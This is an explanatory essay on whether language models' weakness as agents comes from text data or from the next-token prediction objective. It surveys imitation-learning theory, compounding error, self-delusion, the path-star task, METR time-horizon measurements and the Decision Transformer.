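# Next-token training on actions and video: is language models' weakness as agents due to text or to prediction?

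## The question, and what would count as an answer

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. An *agent* is a system that works through a task by taking actions, reading the results and choosing what to do next. For years, language models were poor agents. They could write fluent prose and argue a case, but they could not reliably carry out long tasks, such as repairing a large program or running an experiment from start to finish.

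There are two common explanations for language models' weakness as agents. One is that people mostly write down conclusions and finished work, and seldom the actions, feedback and corrections behind them. The other is that models are trained to predict the next item in a record, which is not the same as pursuing a result. Studying language models alone does little to help us choose between these explanations, because the models are trained both on text and to predict. But researchers have also trained models in the same or a closely related way on chess moves, game logs, screen recordings, robot demonstrations, video and planetary orbits. If some of these models act well, training on prediction cannot fully explain the weakness.

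### One formula for words, button presses and video

Before training, software cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For a sequence x_1, x_2, … x_T, the model gives each token a probability based on all the tokens before it, and training lowers the loss

L = Σ_t −log p(x_t | x_<t)

where x_<t stands for everything before position t. If the model gives the actual next token a probability of 1, that position adds nothing to the loss; if it gives a probability near 0, the position adds a great deal. *Next-token prediction* means training a network to lower this sum.

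Nothing in the formula refers to language. Suppose a sequence has three tokens and the model gives the actual tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. In natural logarithms the loss is 0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22 = 2.30, whatever the tokens stand for:

| Position | Probability | Loss | Words | Button presses | Video codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 | the | forward | 412 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.39 | door | forward | 87 |
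| 3 | 0.8 | 0.22 | opens | jump | 87 |

The video codes come from a separate network, which divides each frame into patches and replaces each patch with the number of the closest entry in a fixed list of visual patterns. A video then becomes a long string of integers, usually hundreds per frame.

Some related systems don't use tokens. They predict the next state as continuous numbers and minimize the squared error (regression), or they learn to remove noise added to future frames or actions (denoising). The term *predictive objective* covers both methods as well as next-token prediction.

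### The vocabulary of acting

The remaining terms come from the study of sequential decisions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) gives a common notation for this field. A *trajectory* is a recorded sequence of observations and actions, (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, …), sometimes with rewards. A *policy* is a rule or model that chooses an action based on what the agent has observed so far. Zhu writes it as π(a_t | h_t, g), the probability of action a_t given the history h_t and the task g.

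*Behaviour cloning* trains a policy to predict a demonstrator's actions by maximising the sum of log π(a_t | h_t, g) over the recorded actions. When the actions are tokens, this is next-token prediction with the sum taken only over the action tokens. *Reinforcement learning* (RL) trains a policy to maximise the expected total reward from its own actions. The behaviour cloning loss has no term for how an episode ended, so a cloned policy can closely match its demonstrator and still fail at the task.

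For that reason it matters whether a test is *closed-loop*, meaning that the model's actions determine what it observes next. Playing a whole game of chess is a closed-loop test, but guessing which move a grandmaster played in a recorded position is not. One odd move in a game can lead to positions that no demonstrator reached, and there are formal arguments about how quickly such errors build up.

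Zhu also makes a point that is central to much of the dispute. Suppose a developer writes a trajectory as a single string, with the task first and then alternating observations and actions. Learning to predict the action tokens trains a policy, while learning to predict the observation tokens trains a *world model*, a model that predicts how an environment will change, often given an action. If the developer puts the later observation before the action, the network becomes an *inverse dynamics model*, which infers the action that led from one observation to the next. The formula is the same in all three cases, and what the network learns depends on the contents and order of the string. A complaint about "next-token prediction" may therefore actually be about what the tokens record.

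### The data explanation

The data explanation is that language models act poorly because text contains too little of what acting requires. Suppose a programmer spends an afternoon on a bug. She reads an error log, suspects the wrong module, tries two changes that break other things, notices a clue in a test result, and then fixes the bug by changing three lines. The public record may contain only those three lines and a one-sentence description. A model trained to predict this record learns what a good fix looks like but gets little practice at recovering from failed attempts.

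Some of the gaps lie in language itself. Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) say in *Why We Need World Models for AGI* that writing reliably under-represents exact quantities such as distances and forces, simultaneous events, and first-person perception. They add that writing records causes, intentions and the order of events well, which is a good part of what a planner needs.

Text contains some trajectories, so the claim that it lacks them is too strong. Software repositories keep commit histories, which record successive edits and sometimes their reversal. Forum threads contain an error message, a suggested fix, a report that it failed and a second suggestion. Chess players have published their games move by move for centuries. Zhu notes more generally that training text contains extensive descriptions of actions and their consequences. The data explanation therefore has to be that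 text contains too few trajectories or that they are incomplete, and sources differ a good deal in both respects. A chess score lets a reader reconstruct every position, while a commit history omits whatever the programmer looked at between edits.

Dialogue is a special case because the words in a conversation are the actions, and a transcript records both what one person said and how the other responded. If the data explanation is right, language models should become good at conversation and persuasion first, which is roughly what happened. The explanation fits video less well. Video holds far more of the physical world than text does, yet, as the roboticist Sergey Levine has pointed out, models trained on text have acquired more general abilities than models trained on video.

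### The objective explanation

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a Turing Award winner, argues forcefully for the objective explanation in a 2025 interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, titled *Richard Sutton*. He objects that language models learn from examples of the form "here's a situation, and here's what a person did". He argues that they can predict what a person would say, but not what will happen. He regards having a goal as the essence of intelligence and denies that next-token prediction supplies one, because a goal has to concern changing the world: "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them." Without a goal, he argues, there is no right thing to say, so the model gets no signal during ordinary use that it has gone wrong.

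Patel objected that predicting a token and then adjusting to the actual one looks like learning from surprise, and that models can abandon a failing approach to a mathematics problem partway through. Developers had also used RL to train language models to gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which suggested to him that imitation gives a useful starting point for learning from experience. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world will send back, and that mathematics is closer to calculation and planning than to learning how the empirical world responds.

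If Sutton is right, a model that copies recorded human actions should share the language models' weakness, because his description of imitation fits the cloning of human players or robot operators as well as it fits text. He does not object to prediction itself. His standard agent has a policy, a value function that estimates how well things are going, a perception component and a model of what follows from each action. He thinks the agent learns this model mainly by predicting what will happen and then looking, with reward playing a small but crucial role. A network that predicts the next frame after a button press is close to what he recommends, though he would want the network to choose the button presses itself. He also faults language models because they stop learning once they are in use. That fault might persist under any choice of training data or objective, and tests of a finished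 model provide little evidence about it.

Alaswad and colleagues argue that there is an "objective-level mismatch" between the next-token loss and the task of learning a transition function, s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t), which gives the next state of the world from the current state and an action. In their view, text is a lossy projection of the state because many different situations can produce the same sentence. A model may still learn to represent the underlying situation, and they cite studies that found such representations inside language models. But the objective does not require those representations to stay consistent as the situation changes, and Alaswad and colleagues expect them to be fragile over long tasks.

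Their argument combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. One is that text is ambiguous, since many situations fit the same sentence. This would make learning harder under any training objective. The other is that nothing in the training loss enforces consistency, even when the data is unambiguous. Complete game records help test the two claims separately because they remove most of the ambiguity and leave the loss unchanged.

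### Karpathy's third view

Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, offered a different history in a later interview, which Patel published as *Andrej Karpathy*. Around 2013, researchers began to train agents by RL on Atari games, and OpenAI followed with a large game-playing effort that Karpathy now calls a misstep. His own project there, part of a programme named Universe, aimed to build an agent that would operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He says it came far too early. An agent that starts from nothing and presses keys at random almost never earns a reward, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Such agents lacked the representational power that a network acquires by predicting internet text, which is why developers now build computer-using agents on top of language models.

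On this account, agents need text pretraining, and it is hardly the cause of their weakness. But Karpathy thinks pretraining gives a network both knowledge and general problem-solving machinery, and that relying on the knowledge may be one reason agents do badly when a task is unlike anything on the internet.

Universe is good evidence that RL with rare rewards fails when it starts from an untrained network. It is weaker evidence about this question, because the Universe agents Karpathy describes learned from reward and not by predicting recorded keystrokes. A better test of his view would compare two networks that learn from the same recorded actions, with only one of them pretrained on language.

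### How large the weakness is now

The explanations were easier to state when language models failed at nearly every long task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the *50% time horizon*, the task length at which an agent is estimated to have an even chance of success. METR measures task length by how long skilled people take on a set of mostly software tasks, then estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the agent's successes and failures. In January, METR (2026) published an estimate of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, added to the series in May 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, more than 270 times as long. According to the notes to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks then in use.

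METR's tasks are self-contained and have success criteria that a program can check, and the people it times come to them with little background. A horizon of 16 hours therefore does not mean that a model can work alone for 16 hours or do whatever an employee does in two days. Success also varies widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

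METR extended its tests in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities needed for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. The new tests include longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

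Agents also do less well in daily work than the horizons suggest. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", but also disclosed that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks agents had completed successfully in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. Newer figures show fast improvement. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the share of tasks agents finished without help rose between March and October 2026, from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Agents did well at monitoring training runs (79%) and badly at writing software for serving models (25%).

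Such company data and METR's chart measure different things, though Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes the gap between them as proof that the chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice. OpenAI counted tasks that its own researchers chose to delegate, and in the September analysis an AI classifier decided which had succeeded. A researcher may also step in to save time when the agent would have finished the task alone. Still, both kinds of evidence suggest that models' weakness as agents has shrunk a great deal on well-specified work with checkable results and much less on work that calls for judgement.

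That pattern cannot show whether the data or the objective was responsible for language models' improvement, because both changed together. RL has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review, and it is easiest to apply where a program can check the answer. RL changes the objective, but it also changes the data. A model in RL training produces its own attempts, observes the results and learns from its failures as well as its successes, and ordinary text lacks this material. Developers have also added records of agents at work to the predictive stages of training.

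### What a test can settle

If a network trained only by next-token prediction on recorded chess moves played whole games well, that would refute the claim that prediction cannot produce competent action. It would not show that text is responsible for language models' weakness as agents. Chess has few rules, its records contain everything a player needs to know about the position, and success at it is little evidence of an ability to run a laboratory. Attributing the weakness to text requires a comparison that varies the text. For example, two similar networks could be trained with the same objective and for the same amount, with only one receiving the actions and corrections, and then tested on the same task.

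Failure is no easier to interpret. A robot that drops a cup may have learned from too few demonstrations with cups, or its training may have given a fumble at the decisive moment no more weight than a harmless earlier deviation. Both explanations may hold, in proportions that vary by task. But if the data explanation is right, adding records of action should help even when the objective stays the same, whereas if the objective explanation is right, those gains should eventually stop without reward or search. Karpathy's account implies that training on recorded actions will give disappointing results unless the network has learned from language first.

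Before a given model counts as evidence for any of these, five checks are necessary:

1. *What did the model predict?* It may have been the actor's next action, the environment's response or both. Sutton's objection applies to the actor's choices much more than to the environment's response.
2. *Who produced the data?* The recorded actions may come from experts, amateurs or another AI system. If that system learned by RL, a model that copies it inherits the benefits of reward without ever receiving any.
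3. *What did the developers add?* Reward labels, search through possible moves and a later stage of RL all supply something beyond prediction.
4. *Was the test closed-loop?* High accuracy on recorded actions may not survive the model's own mistakes.
5. *What was the control?* Beating random play shows that the model learned something. Only a comparison that changes the data or the objective alone can show which of them made the difference.

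An experiment by Alaswad and colleagues shows how much the answers can matter. They invented a two-player game, FLUX, played on a row of five small numbers. Players take turns doubling or halving one number, rounding down, and a number that reaches zero disappears. The Shrinker wins if only one number is left. The Amplifier wins if the sum passes 20, or if at least three numbers remain at move 15. Three language models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all far behind the best of 2026) received the rules and the board in words and answered with moves. They played against an RL agent that stored a value for each position it had met. The RL agent won 79% of the games and the language models won 11%. Invalid moves accounted for the rest.

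The test was closed-loop, but it does poorly on the other checks for evidence about prediction. The language models had been through instruction tuning, and DeepSeek-R1 through RL as well, so they were not products of prediction alone. They had also never played FLUX, while their opponent had trained on 30,000 games. Other results in the same paper make it doubtful that the game exposed a lack of long-range planning. Against the trained Shrinker, an Amplifier that moved at random won about one game in ten, and the language models in that role won between 10% and 16%. A hand-written rule that looked one move ahead won every time. Alaswad and colleagues describe FLUX as an illustrative case study that cannot support a general claim about language models. To separate the effect of the objective from that of the data, the study would also have needed to test a network trained by next-token prediction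 on records of skilled FLUX games.

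## Three arguments that predicting well is not enough to act well

Sutton's case against imitation depends on what counts as a goal, which is hard to test. Other researchers have made narrower arguments with stated assumptions and numbers. These arguments all have to overcome a simple defence of prediction. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its items, each given the items before it. A next-token predictor that got all of these probabilities right would reproduce the behaviour in its training records exactly, so if the records came from a skilled actor, it would look just as skilled. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, call this defence tempting but think it is incomplete.

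Real predictors always make some errors, and small errors can grow once a model's actions determine what it sees next. Even a perfect predictor can act wrongly if the expert it copies knew something that the records leave out. And for some tasks, next-token training may never produce an accurate predictor.

### Small errors that grow

Suppose an expert drives a kart around a track, making T steering decisions, and a cloned policy learns from recordings of the drive. In the situations the expert meets, the policy disagrees with the expert with average probability ε. Each decision gets a penalty between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible).

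Until the policy chooses a different action from the expert, it stays in situations the expert also meets, so the chance that it deviates at least once in T steps is at most εT. After a deviation, the kart may be somewhere the expert never drove. Training gives no guarantee about what the policy does there, so in the worst case the loss is 1 at every remaining step, or at most T in total. The expected extra loss is therefore at most εT × T = εT². *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) credits this bound to earlier work by Ross and Bagnell and notes that on some tasks the loss does grow this fast.

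With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 0.001 × 100² = 10. About one run in ten contains a disagreement, and each of those runs can have up to 100 spoiled steps. If a mistake spoiled only the step on which it happened, the expected number of spoiled steps would be 0.001 × 100 = 0.1. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the bound from 10 to 40, but raises the 0.1 only to 0.2. The bound is somewhat pessimistic because a mistake at step 60 can't spoil the 59 steps before it. Allowing for this roughly halves the 10. Ross and colleagues also cite a sequence-prediction problem, devised by Kääriäinen, in which the expected number of mistakes has an exact formula, which gives about 4.7 for the same ε and T.

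Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). It starts with ordinary cloning. Then the learner drives, and the expert labels each situation the learner reaches with the action the expert would have taken. These labels go into the dataset, the learner retrains on everything collected so far, and the cycle repeats.

To see why this helps, let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. Suppose the expert controls a whole run, and the learner then takes over the first step, then the first two steps, and so on. Each extension changes the result only if the learner picks a different action from the expert at the added step. That happens with average probability ε, now measured on the learner's own situations, and adds at most u. After T extensions the total is at most uεT. In the example, this is 0.1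 if u is 1, and 0.5 if recovering from a mistake takes the equivalent of five bad steps. (DAgger's full guarantee adds a constant that does not grow with T.) But if even the expert cannot recover from a mistake, u can be as large as T, and the quadratic bound returns.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track floating in space. Ordinary cloning did not improve as the human expert recorded more laps, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the policy never fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them and never showed how to get free. DAgger helped much less in handwriting recognition, raising character accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. In that task, the model's output affects only a small part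 of its next input, the previous letter.

DAgger still trains the policy to predict the expert's action, but it changes the situations in the data. That fits the data explanation better than the objective explanation, although somebody has to run the learner to find out which situations to include.

### When the length of the task stops mattering

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the quadratic bound does not imply that cloning is unsuitable for long tasks when the policy is trained with the log loss, the loss used in next-token prediction.

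They analyse whole runs instead of single steps. Let R be the largest total reward available in a run, and p the chance that the policy and the expert disagree anywhere in it. The policy then loses at most R × p. If the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation, p is the same whether the expert or the policy is in control, because the two runs are identical up to the first disagreement. Accuracy on the expert's recordings therefore carries over to the policy's own runs. Minimising the log loss amounts to fitting the probabilities of whole trajectories, which keeps p small. With n recordings and N candidate policies, the loss of reward is at most

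8R · log(2N/δ) / n

with probability 1 − δ, and T does not appear.

This agrees with the earlier calculation. A policy that errs independently at one step in a thousand has a probability p of about 0.1 of disagreeing with the expert at least once in 100 steps, so it can still lose about 100 × 0.1 = 10. Foster and colleagues add that p need not grow with the length of the task. If p is 0.001 for the whole run, the policy loses at most 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, and the expert never has to correct it.

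The result requires the candidate policies to include the expert's. If the network can't represent the expert, the dependence on length can return. The policy should also use the same parameters at every step, as transformers (the networks behind most language models) do. If it learned a separate rule for each step, log N would grow with T and the dependence on length would return. When the expert's choices are partly random and every step carries a reward, the number of recordings needed can grow with T² whatever the method, even if the learner can consult the expert. Human records often fit this last case, since people facing the same situation twice don't reliably do the same thing.

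Foster and colleagues trained experts and then cloned each into a fresh network of the same design, so the clone could in principle match its expert. In a walking simulation and the Atari game Beamrider, longer episodes did not make the clone worse relative to the expert. Longer strings did make the clone worse relative to the expert in a small language task, where the model had to close nested brackets in the right order. They attribute this to the expert, which had to be more complex to handle longer strings.

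These results weaken the popular argument that small error rates per token make a language model's long outputs unreliable. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, an answer of 200 tokens contains an error more than 86% of the time. Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025), in *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*, likewise attribute the accumulation of errors in long outputs to the next-token objective. But the calculation assumes a fixed error rate per token and treats any departure from one correct answer as fatal. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that a program wrapped around the model could check for errors and go back. An agent that runs its code and reads the error message can also correct its mistakes, if it has learned how to use the message.

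### Why a steering angle is harder than a chess move

Foster and colleagues' guarantee requires the policy to match the expert's action exactly. That is possible for a chess move or a word, but not for a steering angle, which varies continuously. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the small remaining differences can grow exponentially. On the problems it constructs, a policy's error when it acts over T steps is at least proportional to 1.05^T times the smallest error achievable on the expert's data, up to a ceiling. 1.05^T is about 130 after 100 steps and over 17,000 after 200.

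In these problems, the learner could be controlling either of two systems, and it has too little data to tell which. Each system's expert keeps that system stable but would destabilise the other. This makes the problems hard even though the expert is smooth and predictable and disturbances to the system die out by themselves. Doing nothing would be safe in both cases, but it would not imitate the expert. In a simulation, sending no control signal, or a random one, produced larger errors than the learned policies at first but smaller ones in the long run.

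This bound applies to any method that learns only from the expert's recordings and returns a simple policy, roughly one that responds smoothly to the current state and adds the same random noise everywhere. It also covers offline RL, which learns from recorded rewards as well as actions, so scoring the recorded actions by their results would not remove the problem. The bound therefore gives little support to the objective explanation.

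More complicated policies do better. In Simchowitz and colleagues' simulation, a diffusion policy, which generates actions by removing noise, drifted less than ordinary cloning. Action chunking, in which the policy predicts several actions and carries them all out before taking a new observation, reduced the drift further. The researchers also prove that simple cloning works if the expert's demonstrations are sufficiently spread out and the expert keeps the system stable. But if the system can be unstable by itself, no method that learns from recordings alone can prevent errors from growing exponentially in the worst case.

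These are worst cases, and many control problems are easier. In Foster and colleagues' walking simulation, which also had continuous actions, the clone did not get worse as episodes grew longer.

### Mistaking a guess for evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a failure that can happen even when every prediction about the expert is correct, whereas compounding error starts with a wrong prediction.

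In their simplest example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog, and each is equally likely to be the one with the prize. An expert is told which box has the prize and always opens it. The records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert was told. Every box opened in these records therefore contains a prize.

A model trained on the records learns that the expert opens box 1 half the time and box 2 half the time, and that a prize always follows. As predictions about the expert, these are perfect. If the model sees the expert open box 1, Bayes' rule gives

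P(prize in 1 | expert opens 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

where the 1 and the 0 are the probabilities that the expert opens box 1 when the prize is in box 1 and in box 2.

When the model chooses a box itself, it has no information about where the prize is, so it samples an action and picks box 1 with probability ½. The model adds that action to its history and computes its next prediction as before. It predicts a prize with probability 1, though the true chance is ½. The model has processed its own guess as if it came from someone who knew the answer, an error Ortega and colleagues call *self-delusion*.

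The model's mistake is to condition on its own action when it should treat the action as an intervention. Conditioning means estimating where the prize is from the cases in which the expert opened box 1. The expert's choice depended on knowledge of the prize's location, so it is evidence of that location. Intervening, written do(open 1), means setting the action from outside, without that knowledge. The choice is then not evidence of the prize's location, and the probability that the prize is in box 1 stays at ½. Once the box is open, its contents are evidence whether the model conditioned or intervened. Ortega and colleagues summarize this by saying that a model can learn from the effects of its actions but not from the actions themselves.

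The delusion does no harm when the model makes only one choice, because no policy could do better than ½, but it becomes very harmful when the model has to act repeatedly. Ortega and colleagues also built a game with five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows the best machine and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the imitator plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should count against machine 3, since a loss is three times as likely on a bad machine as on the best one. But an imitator that conditions on its own action also counts the choice of machine 3 as evidence for it, because the expert is six times as likely to choose a machine if it is the best. The odds that machine 3 is the best one, compared with any given alternative, are therefore multiplied by 6 × ⅓ = 2, so the imitator becomes more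 confident in machine 3 after losing on it.

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds with each method. When the model conditioned on its own actions, it settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs. In one of those, it played the same bad machine 19 times and won five times. When it treated its actions as interventions, it tried more machines early on and was mostly playing the best one by the end of each run.

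Better prediction would not help, because the model already represented the expert exactly. The remedy is a different training procedure, which Ortega and colleagues call counterfactual teaching. During training, the learner's chosen action enters the history. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, then reveals what they would have done, and the loss penalises the learner for giving the expert's action a low probability. Because the learner's own uninformed choices fill the history, the network learns that they carry no information about the hidden fact. As with DAgger, an expert has to respond to situations that the learner creates. But DAgger's advantage over cloning shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert, while the bias that counterfactual teaching corrects persists however large the network or the dataset.

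Recordings alone are not enough in general. If the learner picks a different action from the one in the recording, the rest of the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Another recording that begins with the learner's action may not show it either, because the hidden fact may have been different there. Ortega and colleagues left open the problem of training only from recordings, and think a solution would need assumptions about what the hidden facts might be. The same flaw can affect policies that developers steer by asking for a high return.

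The problem arises only when something relevant is hidden from the model. If the model also sees where the prize is, conditioning and intervening give the same answer. The problem is also small in practice when the observations soon reveal what the expert knew. In chess, both players see the whole board, although a player's plans remain hidden. Ordinary RL avoids the problem because its algorithms treat an action as something the agent sets, not as evidence about the world.

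Language models are more exposed, since people write with knowledge and intentions that they leave out of the text. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that keeps announcing cheeseburgers after a customer has corrected it, because it treats its earlier statement as if an informed person had made it. A programming agent could fail similarly. In public repositories, a confident edit to a module usually means that the programmer had found the bug there. An agent that makes the same edit as a guess might treat the edit as evidence that the bug is in that module, and keep looking there after the tests fail. If the repository also recorded how the programmer found the bug, less of the knowledge behind the edit would be hidden, and the agent would be less likely to treat its own guess as informed.

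### The first step that training does not teach

Critics who say that next-token predictors fail because their errors accumulate usually assume that training has made the predictor accurate. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this concedes too much, and they designed a task on which training fails to produce an accurate predictor.

The standard training method is *teacher forcing*. When a model learns to predict the fifth token of an answer, it sees the correct first four, even if it would have got them wrong itself. The task uses a *path-star graph*, in which several arms spread out from one starting node. The prompt lists the connections in shuffled order, then names the start and the end of one arm, and the model must write out the path between them. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives an example with three arms:

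- 4 → 8 → 2 → 7
- 4 → 5 → 10 → 6
- 4 → 9 → 1 → 3

If the start is 4 and the goal is 7, the answer is 4, 8, 2, 7. The only real decision is to go to 8 first. You can easily find that move by working backwards from 7 to 2 to 8.

Under teacher forcing, the model doesn't need to work backwards for most of the answer. Given 8, it can find the connection that begins with 8 and copy its other end, 2. It can get 7 from 2 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the *Clever Hans cheat*, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's involuntary cues. The cheat fails only at the first decision, because the start is connected to every arm.

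The later nodes could have helped the model learn that decision, because they contain the route back from the goal. But once the model can predict them by copying, they contribute almost nothing to the loss, so training no longer pushes it to represent the whole path. It has to learn the first decision from one token, and in Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments it never does. It picks one of the d arms at random, with a 1/d chance of being right, and follows that arm to its end. With five arms, it gets 20% of the paths right. If each path has five nodes including the start, the same model still predicts 84% of the tokens correctly when it sees the correct earlier ones, so token accuracy can be high even when the model hasn't learned the only hard decision.

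Two versions of the language model GPT-2 failed in this way, as did Mamba, a network with a different architecture. More data did not help, and the test graphs came from the same distribution as the training graphs. The failure occurs before any mistakes can accumulate, although *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) links it to errors in use, where a model that has not learned the early decision gets it wrong and then has to continue from its own mistake. A program could check where the path ends and ask again, and with five arms it would need about five attempts on average, so Bachmann and Nagarajan's conclusion that no wrapper could recover a plan from such a model seems too strong for this task. Retrying is much less practical when the model has to make many such decisions, or when nobody can easily tell that one was wrong.

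### Fixes and a dispute about the cause

Bachmann and Nagarajan's simplest fix is to have the model write the path backwards. Every step is then an easy lookup, and the model learns the task perfectly with the same next-token loss. They also tried a "teacherless" method, which replaces the correct earlier nodes with dummy tokens so that the model can't copy them and must predict the whole path from the prompt. This solved the task in 5 of 15 experiments, by Frydenlund's count. Teacherless training is part of a wider effort to make models predict several future tokens at once. Wyatt and colleagues describe one common design, in which a shared network feeds several output layers, each predicting a different upcoming token.

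Frydenlund reproduced the original failure but doubts that teacher forcing fully explains it. He trained a small transformer to predict only the first node after the start, which removes the later nodes and any chance to cheat. It still failed in all 11 training runs at every number of arms from two to five, so the cheat cannot be interfering directly with the first decision. Bachmann and Nagarajan report the same experiment in the final version of their paper. According to Frydenlund, they hold that the cheat uses up information in the later nodes that the model needs, and that a model that never sees those nodes lacks this information too. This fits the result but does not explain why naming the goal is not enough for the model to learn from.

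Frydenlund then changed how the prompt presented the graph, keeping teacher forcing and the next-token loss:

| Order of connections | Position of the question | 2 arms | 3 arms | 4 arms | 5 arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All shuffled | After the graph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All shuffled | Before the graph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Each arm kept in order | After the graph | 100% | 36% | 9% | 9% |
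| Each arm kept in order | Before the graph | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each percentage is the share of training runs that learned the task. A transformer of this kind reads from left to right, so if the question comes last, the network has to process the graph without knowing which arm matters. Shuffling the connections breaks up the arms, making them even harder to represent. Frydenlund's results show that the loss and teacher forcing are not enough to cause the failure. They do not show that next-token training can solve the original version, because, as he acknowledges, keeping the arms in order makes the task easier.

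Some evidence also suggests that language models learn to look ahead from ordinary text. Wyatt and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of the next-token objective, cite a study in which a simple probe of the middle layers of the language model GPT-J-6B could predict the output two or three tokens ahead. An agent has to plan much further ahead than that, but the result means next-token training does not rule out all lookahead.

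The backwards fix is also relevant to the data explanation. Written answers often follow the order that suits a reader rather than the order in which the author worked them out. In the path-star task, the working runs from the goal back to the start, and the difficulty disappears when the training text follows that order.

### Loss, coverage or use

Compounding error comes mostly from gaps in what the training data covers. DAgger fixes it by adding situations that the expert never got into, and Simchowitz and colleagues find that more varied demonstrations can make ordinary cloning work where recorded rewards cannot. The loss function also matters, since Foster and colleagues' result depends on log loss, but language models already use that loss.

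Self-delusion comes from using a predictor as an actor. The model is trained to predict what an informed expert would do next, and it goes wrong when its own guesses replace the expert's actions in the history. Recording what the expert knew would fix this, but collecting more recordings of the same kind would not.

The path-star failure is the best candidate for a failure caused by the loss itself. The prompt contains all the information the model needs, there is plenty of training data, and the model fails on graphs just like those it trained on. But a model trained with the same loss succeeds when the prompt or the answer is in a different order, so the failure comes from how the loss interacts with the format of the data.

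On this evidence, chess should be among the easiest cases for a cloned policy, because its moves are discrete and the whole board is visible. Compounding error should be a bigger problem for robots, and self-delusion for agents that copy well-informed people. Causal confusion is a separate fault, in which a cloned policy relies on a cue that accompanied the expert's action but did not cause it.

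## Game and robot logs: the Decision Transformer, Gato and Algorithm Distillation

The behaviour cloning loss has no term for how an episode ended. One remedy is to keep the loss and add the result to the sequence the model reads. This is easy with logs of games and simulated robots, because the software already records a reward at every step. Offline RL can learn from the same logs, so the two approaches can be compared directly.

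### Asking for a score

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, built the best-known model of this kind. Before each action, their training sequence contains the *return-to-go*, the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode:

R̂_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_T

An episode then reads R̂_1, s_1, a_1, R̂_2, s_2, a_2 and so on, where s_t is the state (such as a game screen or the joint angles of a simulated robot) and a_t is the action. If the rewards in an episode were 0, 2, 0 and 3, the returns-to-go R̂_1 to R̂_4 are 5, 5, 3 and 3. These numbers depend on later rewards, so the researchers calculate them from the log after the episode ends.

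The network is a transformer of the same design as GPT. It reads the last K steps (30 in most of the Atari games) and predicts the action at each one. For button presses, the loss is the next-token loss, summed over the actions only:

L = Σ_t −log π(a_t | R̂_1, s_1, a_1, …, R̂_t, s_t)

For continuous actions, the training loss is the squared error. The Decision Transformer learns to predict only actions, so it is a policy rather than a world model. Chen and colleagues also tried training it to predict states and returns, but this did not improve its performance.

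At test time there are no future rewards to add up, so the user supplies a target. If the target is 5 and the first action earns nothing, the next return-to-go is still 5. If the second action earns 2, the program lowers it to 3, and the model then acts as the logged agents did when they went on to earn 3 more points. The model does no search, and its training does not maximise reward.

Asking for a return amounts to reweighting the logged behaviour. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write the policy that a perfect learner would reach as

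π(a | s, R) = β(a | s) × P(R | s, a) / P(R | s)

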